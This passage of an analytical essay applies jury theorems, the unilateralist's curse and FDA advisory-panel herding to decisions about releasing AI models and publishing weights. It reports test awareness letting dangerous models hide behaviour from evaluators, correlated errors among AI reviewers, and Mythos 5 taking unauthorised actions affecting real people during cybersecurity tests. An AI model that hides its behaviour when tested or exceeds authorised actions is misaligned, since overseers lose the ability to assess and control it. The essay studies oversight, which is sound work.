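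Condorcet's theorem still applies, but to the reading of the evidence. As the group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the perfect reader. The perfect reader is right with probability *e*, so the group's accuracy approaches *e* and stops there. If *M* is the chance that a majority of *n* judges reads the evidence correctly, the chance that the majority gets the truth is

$$P_n = eM + (1-e)(1-M)$$

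The second term covers lucky mistakes, in which the evidence is misleading and the majority misreads it. These become rarer as the group grows.

Suppose the evidence points the right way 90% of the time and each judge reads it correctly 75% of the time. A judge can be right by reading accurate evidence correctly (0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5%) or by misreading misleading evidence (0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5%), for a total of 70%. With eleven judges, the majority reads the evidence correctly 96.6% of the time and is right about 87% of the time. The last column below gives the accuracy of judges who are also right 70% of the time, but whose errors are fully independent.

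| Number of judges | Majority right, shared evidence | Majority right, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 78% |
| 11 | 87% | 92% |
| 25 | 90% | 98% |
| 101 | 90% | over 99.9% |

With three judges, sharing evidence lowers the group's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The loss is greater for larger panels, and with 25 judges the group is nearly as accurate as its evidence allows.

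Dietrich and List also showed that shared evidence limits how confident anyone should be in the verdict. If safe and dangerous are initially equally likely, a unanimous vote by eleven independent judges with competence 0.7 gives odds of about 11,000 to one that they are right. In the shared-evidence example, a unanimous vote gives odds of about 6.8 to one with three judges and almost nine to one with eleven, and the odds never exceed nine to one, however many judges vote. Dietrich and List note that a jury may therefore be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, however large it is. A company that wanted to be 99% sure before releasing a model could not reach that confidence by asking more people to read the same test results.

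A single figure for *e* can also hide a large difference between the two kinds of error. Test awareness makes evidence about dangerous models much less reliable than evidence about safe ones, because a safe model has no dangerous behavior to conceal. Suppose nine models in ten are safe, and the evidence is right about 98% of the safe ones but only 18% of the dangerous ones. The evidence is still right 90% of the time overall, but a very large group relying on it would catch only 18% of the dangerous models.

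For Mythos 5.2, nobody knows *e*. Agreement among the assessors can't reveal it either, since they would agree just as readily on misleading evidence.

### AI models as extra reviewers

AI models are cheap enough that a company could put a hundred of them on a panel, and they already do some review work. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that having one language model review another's actions and reasoning is now common. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from Claude models. The report also lists undetected test awareness among its limitations.

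Such reviewers add more if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both company and architecture differed.

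That last result undermines the plan of using the best model from each company. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade another's. When both models make the same mistake, it counts as a correct answer, so the grades are too high.

We can draw only limited conclusions about safety reviews from this. Two judges who are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always give the same answer, so what matters is how often they are wrong about the same cases, which the 60% figure doesn't measure. The models are also old by now, and they were answering exam questions. Still, models that learn from much the same text probably have related blind spots about AI risk. Järviniemi and colleagues found problems similar to Mythos 5's, though less pronounced, in other companies' models.

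*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) uses the opinion-leader model to turn the earlier limit on copying into a limit on correlation. If the leader is exactly as competent as the judges, the correlation between two judges' votes is the square of the probability that a judge copies the leader. For a yes-or-no question, a group's chance of being right is guaranteed to approach certainty as the group grows if the correlation is below about 0.20 for judges with competence 0.9, 0.08 for competence 0.7, and 0.03 for competence 0.6.

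These limits are strict enough that the judges in the worked example exceed the one for their competence with a correlation of only 0.11. But a panel whose correlation is below the limit can still have a ceiling. If each judge in the example read the evidence correctly 60% of the time instead of 75%, each would be right 58% of the time, and their correlation would fall to 0.015. That is below Karge's limit of about 0.019 for that competence, yet the group still could not exceed 90% accuracy. The ceiling remains because these judges have only the shared evidence, whereas Karge's judges sometimes ignore the leader and look for themselves.

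Users of an AI panel see only the votes, which are easy to misread. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel of independent advisers would look divided, with at least two votes on each side. Twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time would look divided about 61% of the time, although their majority would be right more than 99.999% of the time. A split is therefore normal in a good panel, but a close vote does make the majority less likely to be right. With fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84% when the vote is eight to six.

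Too little disagreement may be the more worrying sign. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent advisers would. If the panel splits less often, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal competence, that is evidence that its members' errors are related. This test would be hard to apply to release decisions because there are so few of them. By the paper's formula, eleven independent reviewers with competence 0.7 would look divided 89% of the time, and the eleven judges who share evidence in the worked example would look divided 80% of the time. A handful of releases would not be enough to detect that difference. However, a company could give its AI reviewers thousands of past cases with known answers and measure their shared errors directly. It would then know how far to trust the panel on cases of that type, but not on a danger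 that no past case contained.

### Which remedies raise the ceiling

The easiest remedy is to have reviewers record their first verdicts in secret, so that nobody can simply follow an earlier one (herding). In the worked example, eleven judges who all copy the first are right 70% of the time, while eleven who read the evidence separately are right 87% of the time. Secrecy can't raise that figure above 90%, because it only helps people read the evidence they have. It would also help if outsiders could compare first drafts with final ones. METR wrote the first draft of its Mythos 5.2 summary, but readers see the version that Anthropic had a chance to edit.

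Separate access for outsiders can mean very different things, as METR's work for Anthropic shows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's own report. The extra readers might find a flaw in its reasoning, but they added no evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also had ten business days to run a small number of its own tests, which produced some new evidence.

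METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is at the other extreme. METR examined internal evidence for it, but other readers benefited less because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company reasonably wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. He used it to dispute the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. So new evidence from one assessor can help an outside reader challenge a verdict, even if the reader can't check how the assessor reached its conclusions.

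Testers also need the developer's consent to access a model. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of UK pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, although it had let UK AISI test Mythos 5. A company that can choose the testers for each model can also decide how much independent evidence exists.

Using different methods can raise the ceiling on accuracy if the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose 33 judges read one body of evidence of the quality in the worked example. Their majority is right 90% of the time. If the same judges are split into three panels of eleven, and each panel reads its own body of evidence, equally good but with independent errors, the majority of the three panels is right 96% of the time.

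Three behavioural tests that the model recognises equally well would not have this effect, because the same fault would spoil all three. More realistic tests might. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated work as a research assistant inside an AI company, and four older models could not reliably tell the transcripts from those of real use. It is doubtful that this would work on Mythos 5.2, because it often suspected that it was being tested. Reading a model's internal states seems more promising as a second method, because it can detect suspicions that the model never mentions, but it is only partly independent if researchers do it during the same tests.

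Records of what a model does in real use are the most valuable evidence to add, because the model has no test to recognise. Early in 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, before using it more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment with continuous monitoring.

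Incidents during testing have already changed Anthropic's assessment of risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026. UK AISI published a report on 4 August. By 1 September, Anthropic had raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 cites incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as a reason. The evaluations had a live internet connection, so the consequences were real whatever the model believed.

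However, incident data comes after the decision it would have informed. Someone also has to notice the incident, and the developer holds most of the records. Gradual release limits how many people a dangerous model can reach before anyone has evidence against it, but this helps only while the developer can still withdraw the model.

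## Publishing model weights, from GPT-2 to today's open models: any one developer can decide

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot get the copies back. Any developer with a capable enough model can publish its weights without asking the others, so the developer least worried about such a model decides whether one is published.

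### GPT-2: OpenAI waited, and two students did not

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that wrote unusually coherent text. OpenAI published a small version with 124 million weights but held back the full one, fearing that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation and spam. It published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. According to OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the staged release gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

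OpenAI knew that others could copy GPT-2. In its announcement, quoted in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, it said it was unsure whether withholding the model was right and mainly hoped to limit how many organisations could publish such a model at first. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from academics, who called the model nothing special and the secrecy a bid for publicity. AI researchers routinely share what they build and expect others to do the same, as Shevlane notes in an Oxford dissertation on the governance of AI research.

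By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. This required every group to hold back. Even if six groups were each independently 90% likely to do so, the chance that all six would is only 53%.

Then two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language modelling, published a full-size copy before OpenAI released the original. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, that many others could replicate it too, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

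When OpenAI published the full model in November, it too said the release would help with detection. Survey respondents had also rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72). Research partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Clark (2024), who worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, wrote in *Import AI 375* that the kinds of misuse the company predicted did occur, but mostly years later and with much better models. Clark thought they were less significant than OpenAI had expected. Clark also suspected that withholding the model provoked more replications than a normal release would have.

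With hindsight, OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model looks like a mistake. It delayed outside researchers by up to nine months, until OpenAI reversed it by publishing the model. If GPT-2 had turned out to be dangerous, nobody could have reversed the students' decision to publish.

### Open weights in late 2026

The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the strongest closed ones. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform close to the frontier. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, as the report's main examples. The companies used the models for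 customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

The committees are mostly worried about dependence on China, but they also found that much of this use is hard to track and warned that removing the models could take years. They compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after Congress first warned about it. The comparison may exaggerate the difficulty for a company that knows which models it runs, since software is easier to replace than hardware. But even if every American company removed a model, all the other copies would remain.

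Anyone with access to a model's weights can publish them. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days. A developer that shares weights with testers therefore increases the number of people who can decide to release them.

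The number of developers who can make this decision also grows as training gets cheaper. Clark's deliberately cautious estimate is that training a model like GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later.

### Why the most optimistic estimate wins

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave the unilateralist's curse its name and a simple model. An initiative has a true value *V* for everyone, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of *N* agents estimates this value with a random error, independent of the others' errors, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. When *V* is negative, an agent goes ahead by mistake if its error is larger than −*V*. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is at most *x*, each agent makes this mistake with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the probability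 that at least one of them does is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N = 1 - F(-V)^N$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, a single agent goes ahead 16% of the time. With four agents, at least one goes ahead about 50% of the time, and with ten, 82%. The chance rises because the highest estimate determines whether anyone goes ahead, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high, just as the winner of an auction tends to have overvalued the prize. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. Bostrom and colleagues call the effect the reverse of Condorcet's theorem, in which the errors of a large group tend to cancel out.

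The curse is strongest when an initiative is only moderately harmful compared with the spread of opinion about it. If the true value is −3 and the errors stay the same size, at least one of ten agents goes ahead only about 1% of the time. But people probably judge catastrophic models less precisely than ordinary ones. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that there is little data on rare disasters, so people rely on theories and reach very different conclusions. If the errors are also three times as large, the probability returns to 82%.

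### Ten developers under different rules

Sah and Stiglitz's comparison of approval structures needs only the two error rates. Suppose ten developers have the same model. Each would wrongly approve it 5% of the time if it were dangerous and wrongly reject it 20% of the time if it were safe, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | A dangerous model gets out | A safe model stays back |
|---|---|---|
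| One developer decides for all | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of ten can release | 40% | about 1 in 10 million |
| Two approvals in sequence | 0.25% | 36% |
| Three of ten must approve | 1.2% | under 0.01% |
| Majority (six of ten) | about 3 in a million | 3.3% |
| All ten must agree | practically never | 89% |

These ten developers are cautious and fairly good judges, yet a dangerous model gets out 40% of the time if any of them can release it. With fifty developers, it would get out 92% of the time. Giving each of the ten a veto practically eliminates that risk but blocks nearly every safe model. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the UN Security Council as an example.

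Requiring two approvals in sequence, for instance from a company and then a government, makes mistakenly releasing a dangerous model twenty times less likely but nearly doubles the chance of mistakenly withholding a safe one. Requiring approval from three of ten developers makes both errors less likely than letting a single developer decide. A group can therefore avoid most of the unilateralist's curse without being very restrictive, since a developer that wants to publish would only have to persuade two others. However, the rule has to bind all ten. If one developer ignores it, the risk that a dangerous model is released rises from 1.2% to about 6%, and if all ten ignore it, the risk returns to 40%.

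Independent judgment makes majority voting more accurate, as in a jury, but it makes mistaken releases more likely when any one developer can publish. If all ten developers relied on the same tests and always reached the same verdict, every rule would have a single developer's error rates of 5% and 20%. Majority voting would become much less accurate, but mistaken releases would fall from 40% to 5% under the rule that lets anyone publish.

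### Three ways to hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, when any member of a group could act alone, each should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways of applying it.

The most obvious remedy is for the parties to share evidence and reasoning until they agree. But this takes time, the parties may not know of each other, and sometimes the information they would need to share is what they disagree about releasing. OpenAI had some of these problems with GPT-2. Talking with other groups meant being frank about proprietary systems, and it was often unclear whom to contact.

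Agents can also correct for the curse on their own, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below their estimate. Before acting, each asks what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. In an example from the paper, true values and errors both vary with a standard deviation of 1, and a sole agent should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two agents, the best threshold for each is 0.54, and with four it is 1. To apply this, a developer needs to know roughly how many others could publish and have some idea of how large its own errors are.

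The third way is to keep one's opinion but let the group decide. The agents can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or each act on their own estimate of how such a vote would go. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias, though few groups would accept that. American biologists took a similar group approach in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium lasted until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

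The case of a second GPT-2 copy shows how an individual might defer to other researchers' concerns. Connor Leahy, a student, announced a plan to publish the copy on 1 July 2019, explained the reasons at length and invited counterarguments. Leahy still intended to publish after an hour's conversation with OpenAI's researchers, but decided against it after talking with Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* recounts that Leahy still stood by most of the original arguments but decided that researchers needed a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before someone built a truly dangerous model.

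This is encouraging, but it was an easy test. Leahy admits in his *Addendum* that the copy was much weaker than OpenAI's model, and probably less dangerous than even the smallest version already available. A developer with a strong model and paying customers would give up much more by waiting.

Deferring to the law works less well across borders. If each country makes its own rules, the most permissive country decides, and Bostrom and colleagues note that this recreates the curse among nations. An American ban on publishing weights would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Who votes also matters, because developers able to build a model have chosen to build it and so may be more optimistic than the people it would affect.

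### Objections to conformity

The unilateralist's curse affects only naive agents, since fully rational ones would allow for it even without communicating. But allowing for it does not make the group accurate. Suppose fifteen developers each independently judge a model correctly 75% of the time, safe and dangerous models are equally common, and both errors are equally bad. If each developer acts on its own judgment, a dangerous model has a 99% chance of being released.

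A rational developer reasons like Dietrich and Spiekermann's juror. Its choice matters only if the other fourteen hold back, which suggests that they saw something wrong, so it holds back too. But if all fifteen hold back regardless of what they saw, their restraint is no evidence of danger, and each should trust its own judgment again. The reasoning becomes consistent if each developer that favours release releases the model about 15% of the time. At least one developer then releases a dangerous model 43% of the time, and all fifteen withhold a safe one 18% of the time.

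That is a large improvement on 99%, but the average error rate is still about 30%. If one of the fifteen were picked at random to decide for everyone, the decision would be wrong 25% of the time, while a majority vote would be wrong about 2% of the time. So even perfectly rational developers would gain a lot from a vote, and real developers are unlikely to calculate this well.

A second objection comes from history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by acting against the prevailing view, including Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made colleagues wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed it. They concede that unilateral action may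 have done more good than harm overall, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies suppressed dissent so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. In Ellsberg's case, a vote that included the public might have favoured the leak.

These replies are plausible, but the examples also differ in how reversible the actions were. Hospital staff could have stopped washing their hands if Semmelweis had been wrong, and Petrov's decision avoided starting something that nobody could undo. Ellsberg's leak is a better precedent for publishing weights than either of these, because it also couldn't be taken back.

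Armstrong adds that institutions often manage the curse without anyone thinking about it. A chemist can advance a promising molecule despite a warning of side effects, because later trials are meant to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. Published weights fit this description well, since people can use them without any further approval.

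Conformity can also entrench a mistake that most people share. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% take their opinion from the same guru. Anything the guru favours then has majority support, although only one person has thought about it. A norm against dissent would make this worse, because a group needs people who seriously consider that it is wrong. The commenter's solution is to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". This seems the right way to apply the principle. For a model developer, it means publishing the argument and the evidence but withholding the weights while others respond, which is more or less what Leahy did.

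### What waiting is worth

A developer can publish model weights after waiting, but can't undo publishing them. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even if publishing immediately would do more good than harm on average.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe. A safe model brings one unit of benefit a month for the next 24 months, and a dangerous one does 100 units of harm. Publishing the weights now has an expected value of 0.9 × 24 − 0.1 × 100 = 11.6. If three months of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, waiting and publishing it only if it is safe has an expected value of 0.9 × 21 = 18.9. On average, waiting gives up 2.7 units of benefit but avoids 10 units of harm.

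The calculation changes if the developer can withdraw the model. Suppose it offers the model from its own servers now, and would notice any danger and shut the model down after a tenth of the harm had occurred. Offering the model this way is worth 0.9 × 24 − 0.1 × 10 = 20.6, which is better than waiting. So the same doubts about a model can justify withholding its weights without justifying withholding access to it.

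Waiting is useful only if the developer learns something. In this example, waiting three months is worthwhile if testing would catch at least 27% of dangerous models without false alarms. OpenAI's nine months with GPT-2 produced useful research on detection and bias, but the misuse it feared came later, with other models, and a longer wait would probably not have revealed much more.

Waiting also achieves nothing if somebody else publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Gokaslan and colleagues made a version of this argument for releasing their copy, with good reason, because other groups had replicated GPT-2. But the argument is dangerous for a whole industry to accept, because if every developer publishes in the expectation that the others will, the model will be released even when all of them think it should not be.

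### What open weights offer in return

But open weights also let people examine a model without the developer's permission. With a closed model, the developer can choose who tests it, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 out of UK pre-release testing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) mentions that auditors may also fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. Open weights remove both problems, and researchers who choose their own methods are more likely to find what the developer missed. Openness can also have unplanned benefits. The dataset Brown students built to copy GPT-2 still had close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

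Much of this scrutiny is possible without publishing the weights. Before releasing the full GPT-2, OpenAI gave four research organisations access to it under legal agreements. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that the developer could not exclude its critics. This would provide independent evidence while the developer could still act on it, but each extra copy of the weights makes a leak more likely.

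Early access for testers does less to reduce the concentration of power. If only closed models are available, a few companies decide what everyone else may do with AI and at what price. Government restrictions on publication also concentrate power, but in the government. Clark, who had helped to defend the GPT-2 decision, came to oppose or doubt several such proposals, including licences for AI developers, partly because governments rarely give up powers. Concentrated power is a serious drawback that jury theorems cannot be used to measure.

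Both considerations favour publishing most models. Once a model is freely available, another with similar abilities adds little danger, while the benefits of competition and scrutiny continue. The case for a collective decision is strongest for the first open model with a new and potentially dangerous ability. Open models are some months behind closed ones, so a closed model will usually have had that ability for a while, and its developer will have records of what went wrong. Developers of open models could learn from those records before publishing, but only if the closed companies share them.

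## Committees that vote on approval: US drug panels and OpenAI's release board

No binding rule requires several AI developers to approve each other's releases, but drug regulation has long used panels that vote on risky products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may be sold in the country. When a decision is difficult, it can ask an advisory committee to discuss the evidence in public and vote. Most members are outside doctors and scientists, and some represent patients or consumers. The FDA can ignore the vote, so formally this is centralized control with collective advice. But thousands of these votes by named experts are on record, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

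### From voting in turn to voting together

In 1999 one of these panels considered rofecoxib, a painkiller better known as Vioxx. The chairman asked each member in turn whether there was adequate evidence to approve it as an analgesic. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) quote the first member called on, who had been hoping not to go first on such a difficult question.

Until 2007, FDA panels voted aloud in seating order. Since then, members have voted simultaneously, usually with electronic devices, and announced their votes afterwards. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) explains that early votes may influence later ones, perhaps without anyone noticing, and that a passionate audience may make this worse. It recommends a thorough discussion before the vote and reading out each member's name and vote afterwards. It advises against secret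 ballots because the public should know which expert holds which opinion.

### How voting in turn wastes evidence

Suppose that a drug is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and that each committee member has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The members all want to decide correctly. They vote in turn, and each hears the earlier votes but not the evidence behind them.

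The first member has only her own evidence, which is favourable, so she votes to approve. The second member's evidence is also favourable, so he approves too. (If it had been unfavourable, the two pieces of evidence would have cancelled out, and we can assume he would have voted to reject.) The third member's evidence is unfavourable, but she can tell from the first two votes that those members had favourable evidence. Each of their pieces of evidence multiplies the odds that the drug is safe by 7/3, and hers divides them by 7/3. The odds are still 7 to 3 that the drug is safe, so it is rational, given what she knows, for her to vote to approve, and she does.

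The fourth member learns nothing from the third member's vote, because she would have approved whatever her evidence showed. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same position she was. Economists call this an information cascade. All eleven members can approve even if nine of them have seen signs of danger. Their unanimous vote gives odds of only 5.4 to one that the drug is safe, while eleven independent votes to approve would give odds of about 11,000 to one.

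A cascade starts once one side leads by two votes. From a tie, the next two votes are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, and otherwise they cancel out. The cascade therefore goes the wrong way about 16% of the time (9/58), no matter how many members have yet to vote.

| Members | Majority right, voting together | Majority right, voting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 78% |
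| 11 | 92% | 84% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 84% |

With three members, the order makes no difference, because the third ignores her evidence only after the first two have settled the majority. In larger panels, the loss closely resembles the effect of shared evidence but is easier to prevent, because the members already have the missing evidence. They only need to describe it or vote before they hear each other's verdicts.

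### How common herding was

Real panels are less extreme than this example. Members talk for most of a day before voting, and someone with strong evidence can break a run of votes. To measure herding, Newham and Midjord collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from transcripts covering 1996 to 2014. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn, compared with 29% when they voted at the same time.

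Experts may vote unanimously because they follow each other or because the answer is clear. Newham and Midjord built a statistical model of how members vote to distinguish the two. In the model, each member receives private evidence of varying strength and votes yes if it meets a personal standard of proof. Some members use only this evidence, while others also consider earlier votes. Newham and Midjord used the simultaneous votes to estimate how much experts agree when nobody can follow anyone else, and the order of yes and no votes in the older meetings to estimate how far members followed each other.

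Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but that only about 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, which the member would have cast differently without hearing the others. Usually a member's own evidence agreed with the earlier votes or was strong enough to outweigh them. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to be open to influence (55% against 38%), and they made up half of the voters in the 88 meetings covered by *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*.

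Voting in turn can make a panel look much more certain than it is. In Newham and Midjord's simulations of evenly balanced questions, it raised the share of unanimous outcomes from 9% to 25%. It also made the simulated panels less accurate than simultaneous voting did, especially when members' evidence was weak or they wrongly assumed that everyone before them had voted independently.

However, these accuracy figures come from the model, and nobody checked them against what happened to the drugs. The model estimates the quality of the experts' evidence mainly from how much they agree, and by that estimate the evidence favors the wrong decision about 20% of the time. If all the experts misread a clinical trial in the same way, their agreement would make their evidence look better than it was.

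### Less herding, or better discussion?

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers another explanation for the fall in unanimity. When everyone votes at the same time, no member can wait to hear what the others think before voting, so members have more reason to question each other beforehand. Using transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, the study found that after the change, members put more of their questions to each other, shared the speaking time more equally and discussed a wider range of topics. When the study controlled for that wider range, the rule's direct effect on unanimity fell by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

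This challenges Newham and Midjord, who use the simultaneous votes to estimate how members would have voted without herding. If the new rule also improved discussion, some of what they count as herding could have come from narrower debate, and their figure of 9% may be too high. But the other study doesn't rule out herding, because panels weren't randomly assigned to broad or narrow discussions, and difficult drugs probably produce both wider debate and more divided votes.

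*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, by contrast, found that members of an FDA panel on heart and circulatory devices were more likely to end up in the minority if they spoke later. Simple herding would produce the opposite pattern. However, the study included only votes with a minority, so it left out the unanimous votes that complete herding would produce.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* also looked at what happened to drugs that a panel recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is a prominent notice on a drug's label about severe risks.

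| Later event | Panel voted in turn | Panel voted together |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Panels didn't achieve this by becoming stricter, since they recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it. But newer drugs had been on sale for less time, and after adjustment for this and other differences, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. Congress also gave the FDA new powers over drug safety in 2007, which makes it harder to credit the voting rule with the improvement. The evidence still favours simultaneous voting, which takes almost no extra effort, but it is weaker than it looks from the raw percentages.

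The value of discussion itself has more support. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024) estimates that deliberation makes FDA panels significantly more accurate, although changing the rules of deliberation or the membership doesn't always help. The best procedure seems to be for members to share evidence freely but keep their verdicts private until everyone has voted.

### Agreement with the FDA is not accuracy

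The FDA usually does what its panels recommend. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the agency had done by November 2022, and found that the two matched 88% of the time. BioWorld reports a lower figure, 78%, from Audrey Zhang's analysis of 376 votes between 2008 and 2015.

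These figures show, at most, that the panels influence the FDA. Daval and colleagues note that the panels may persuade the agency, but that members may also be good at predicting what it would do anyway, or the agency may set up a panel to favour the decision it wants. Even perfect agreement could therefore come from a panel that predicted every decision and contributed nothing.

How lenient the FDA looks compared with its panels also depends on when its decisions are counted. One year after the vote, it had followed 85% of favourable votes and 88% of unfavourable ones. By November 2022, it had approved 97% of new drugs with a favourable vote and a third of those with an unfavourable one. The median delay between an unfavourable vote and approval was 700 days, long enough for new evidence to appear. In six cases a panel first voted against a drug and later voted for it. Those panels may have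 corrected a mistaken hold, or both votes may have been right given the evidence at the time.

To judge whether the votes were correct, we would need to know how the drugs turned out. Withdrawals and warnings reveal some mistaken releases, but a drug that never goes on sale leaves much less evidence of a mistaken hold. Even a withdrawal can be ambiguous. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm despite a nearly unanimous panel vote against it. Its maker, Biogen, stopped selling it in 2024 but cited other priorities, which doesn't prove the panel right. Vioxx's manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but the panel that said it relieved pain had answered that question correctly.

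The FDA also chooses which drugs go to a panel. It tends to choose difficult ones, so comparing its record on these drugs with its record on the rest would be unfair to the panels. It consults panels less often than it used to, with meetings falling from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

Panels and FDA staff still disagree. In July 2026 a panel supported Replimune's melanoma drug despite persistent concerns among the agency's scientists (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). The same month, another panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence of safety or benefit (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Panels can also be demanding. Outside experts on one panel decided that Capricor had not proved its treatment's benefits (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*).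 It is too early to say who was right in any of these cases.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that members' expertise predicted their votes better than financial ties did, though some critics suspect that money explains favourable votes. It found only a weak link between financial ties and voting for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a negative link under a broader one.

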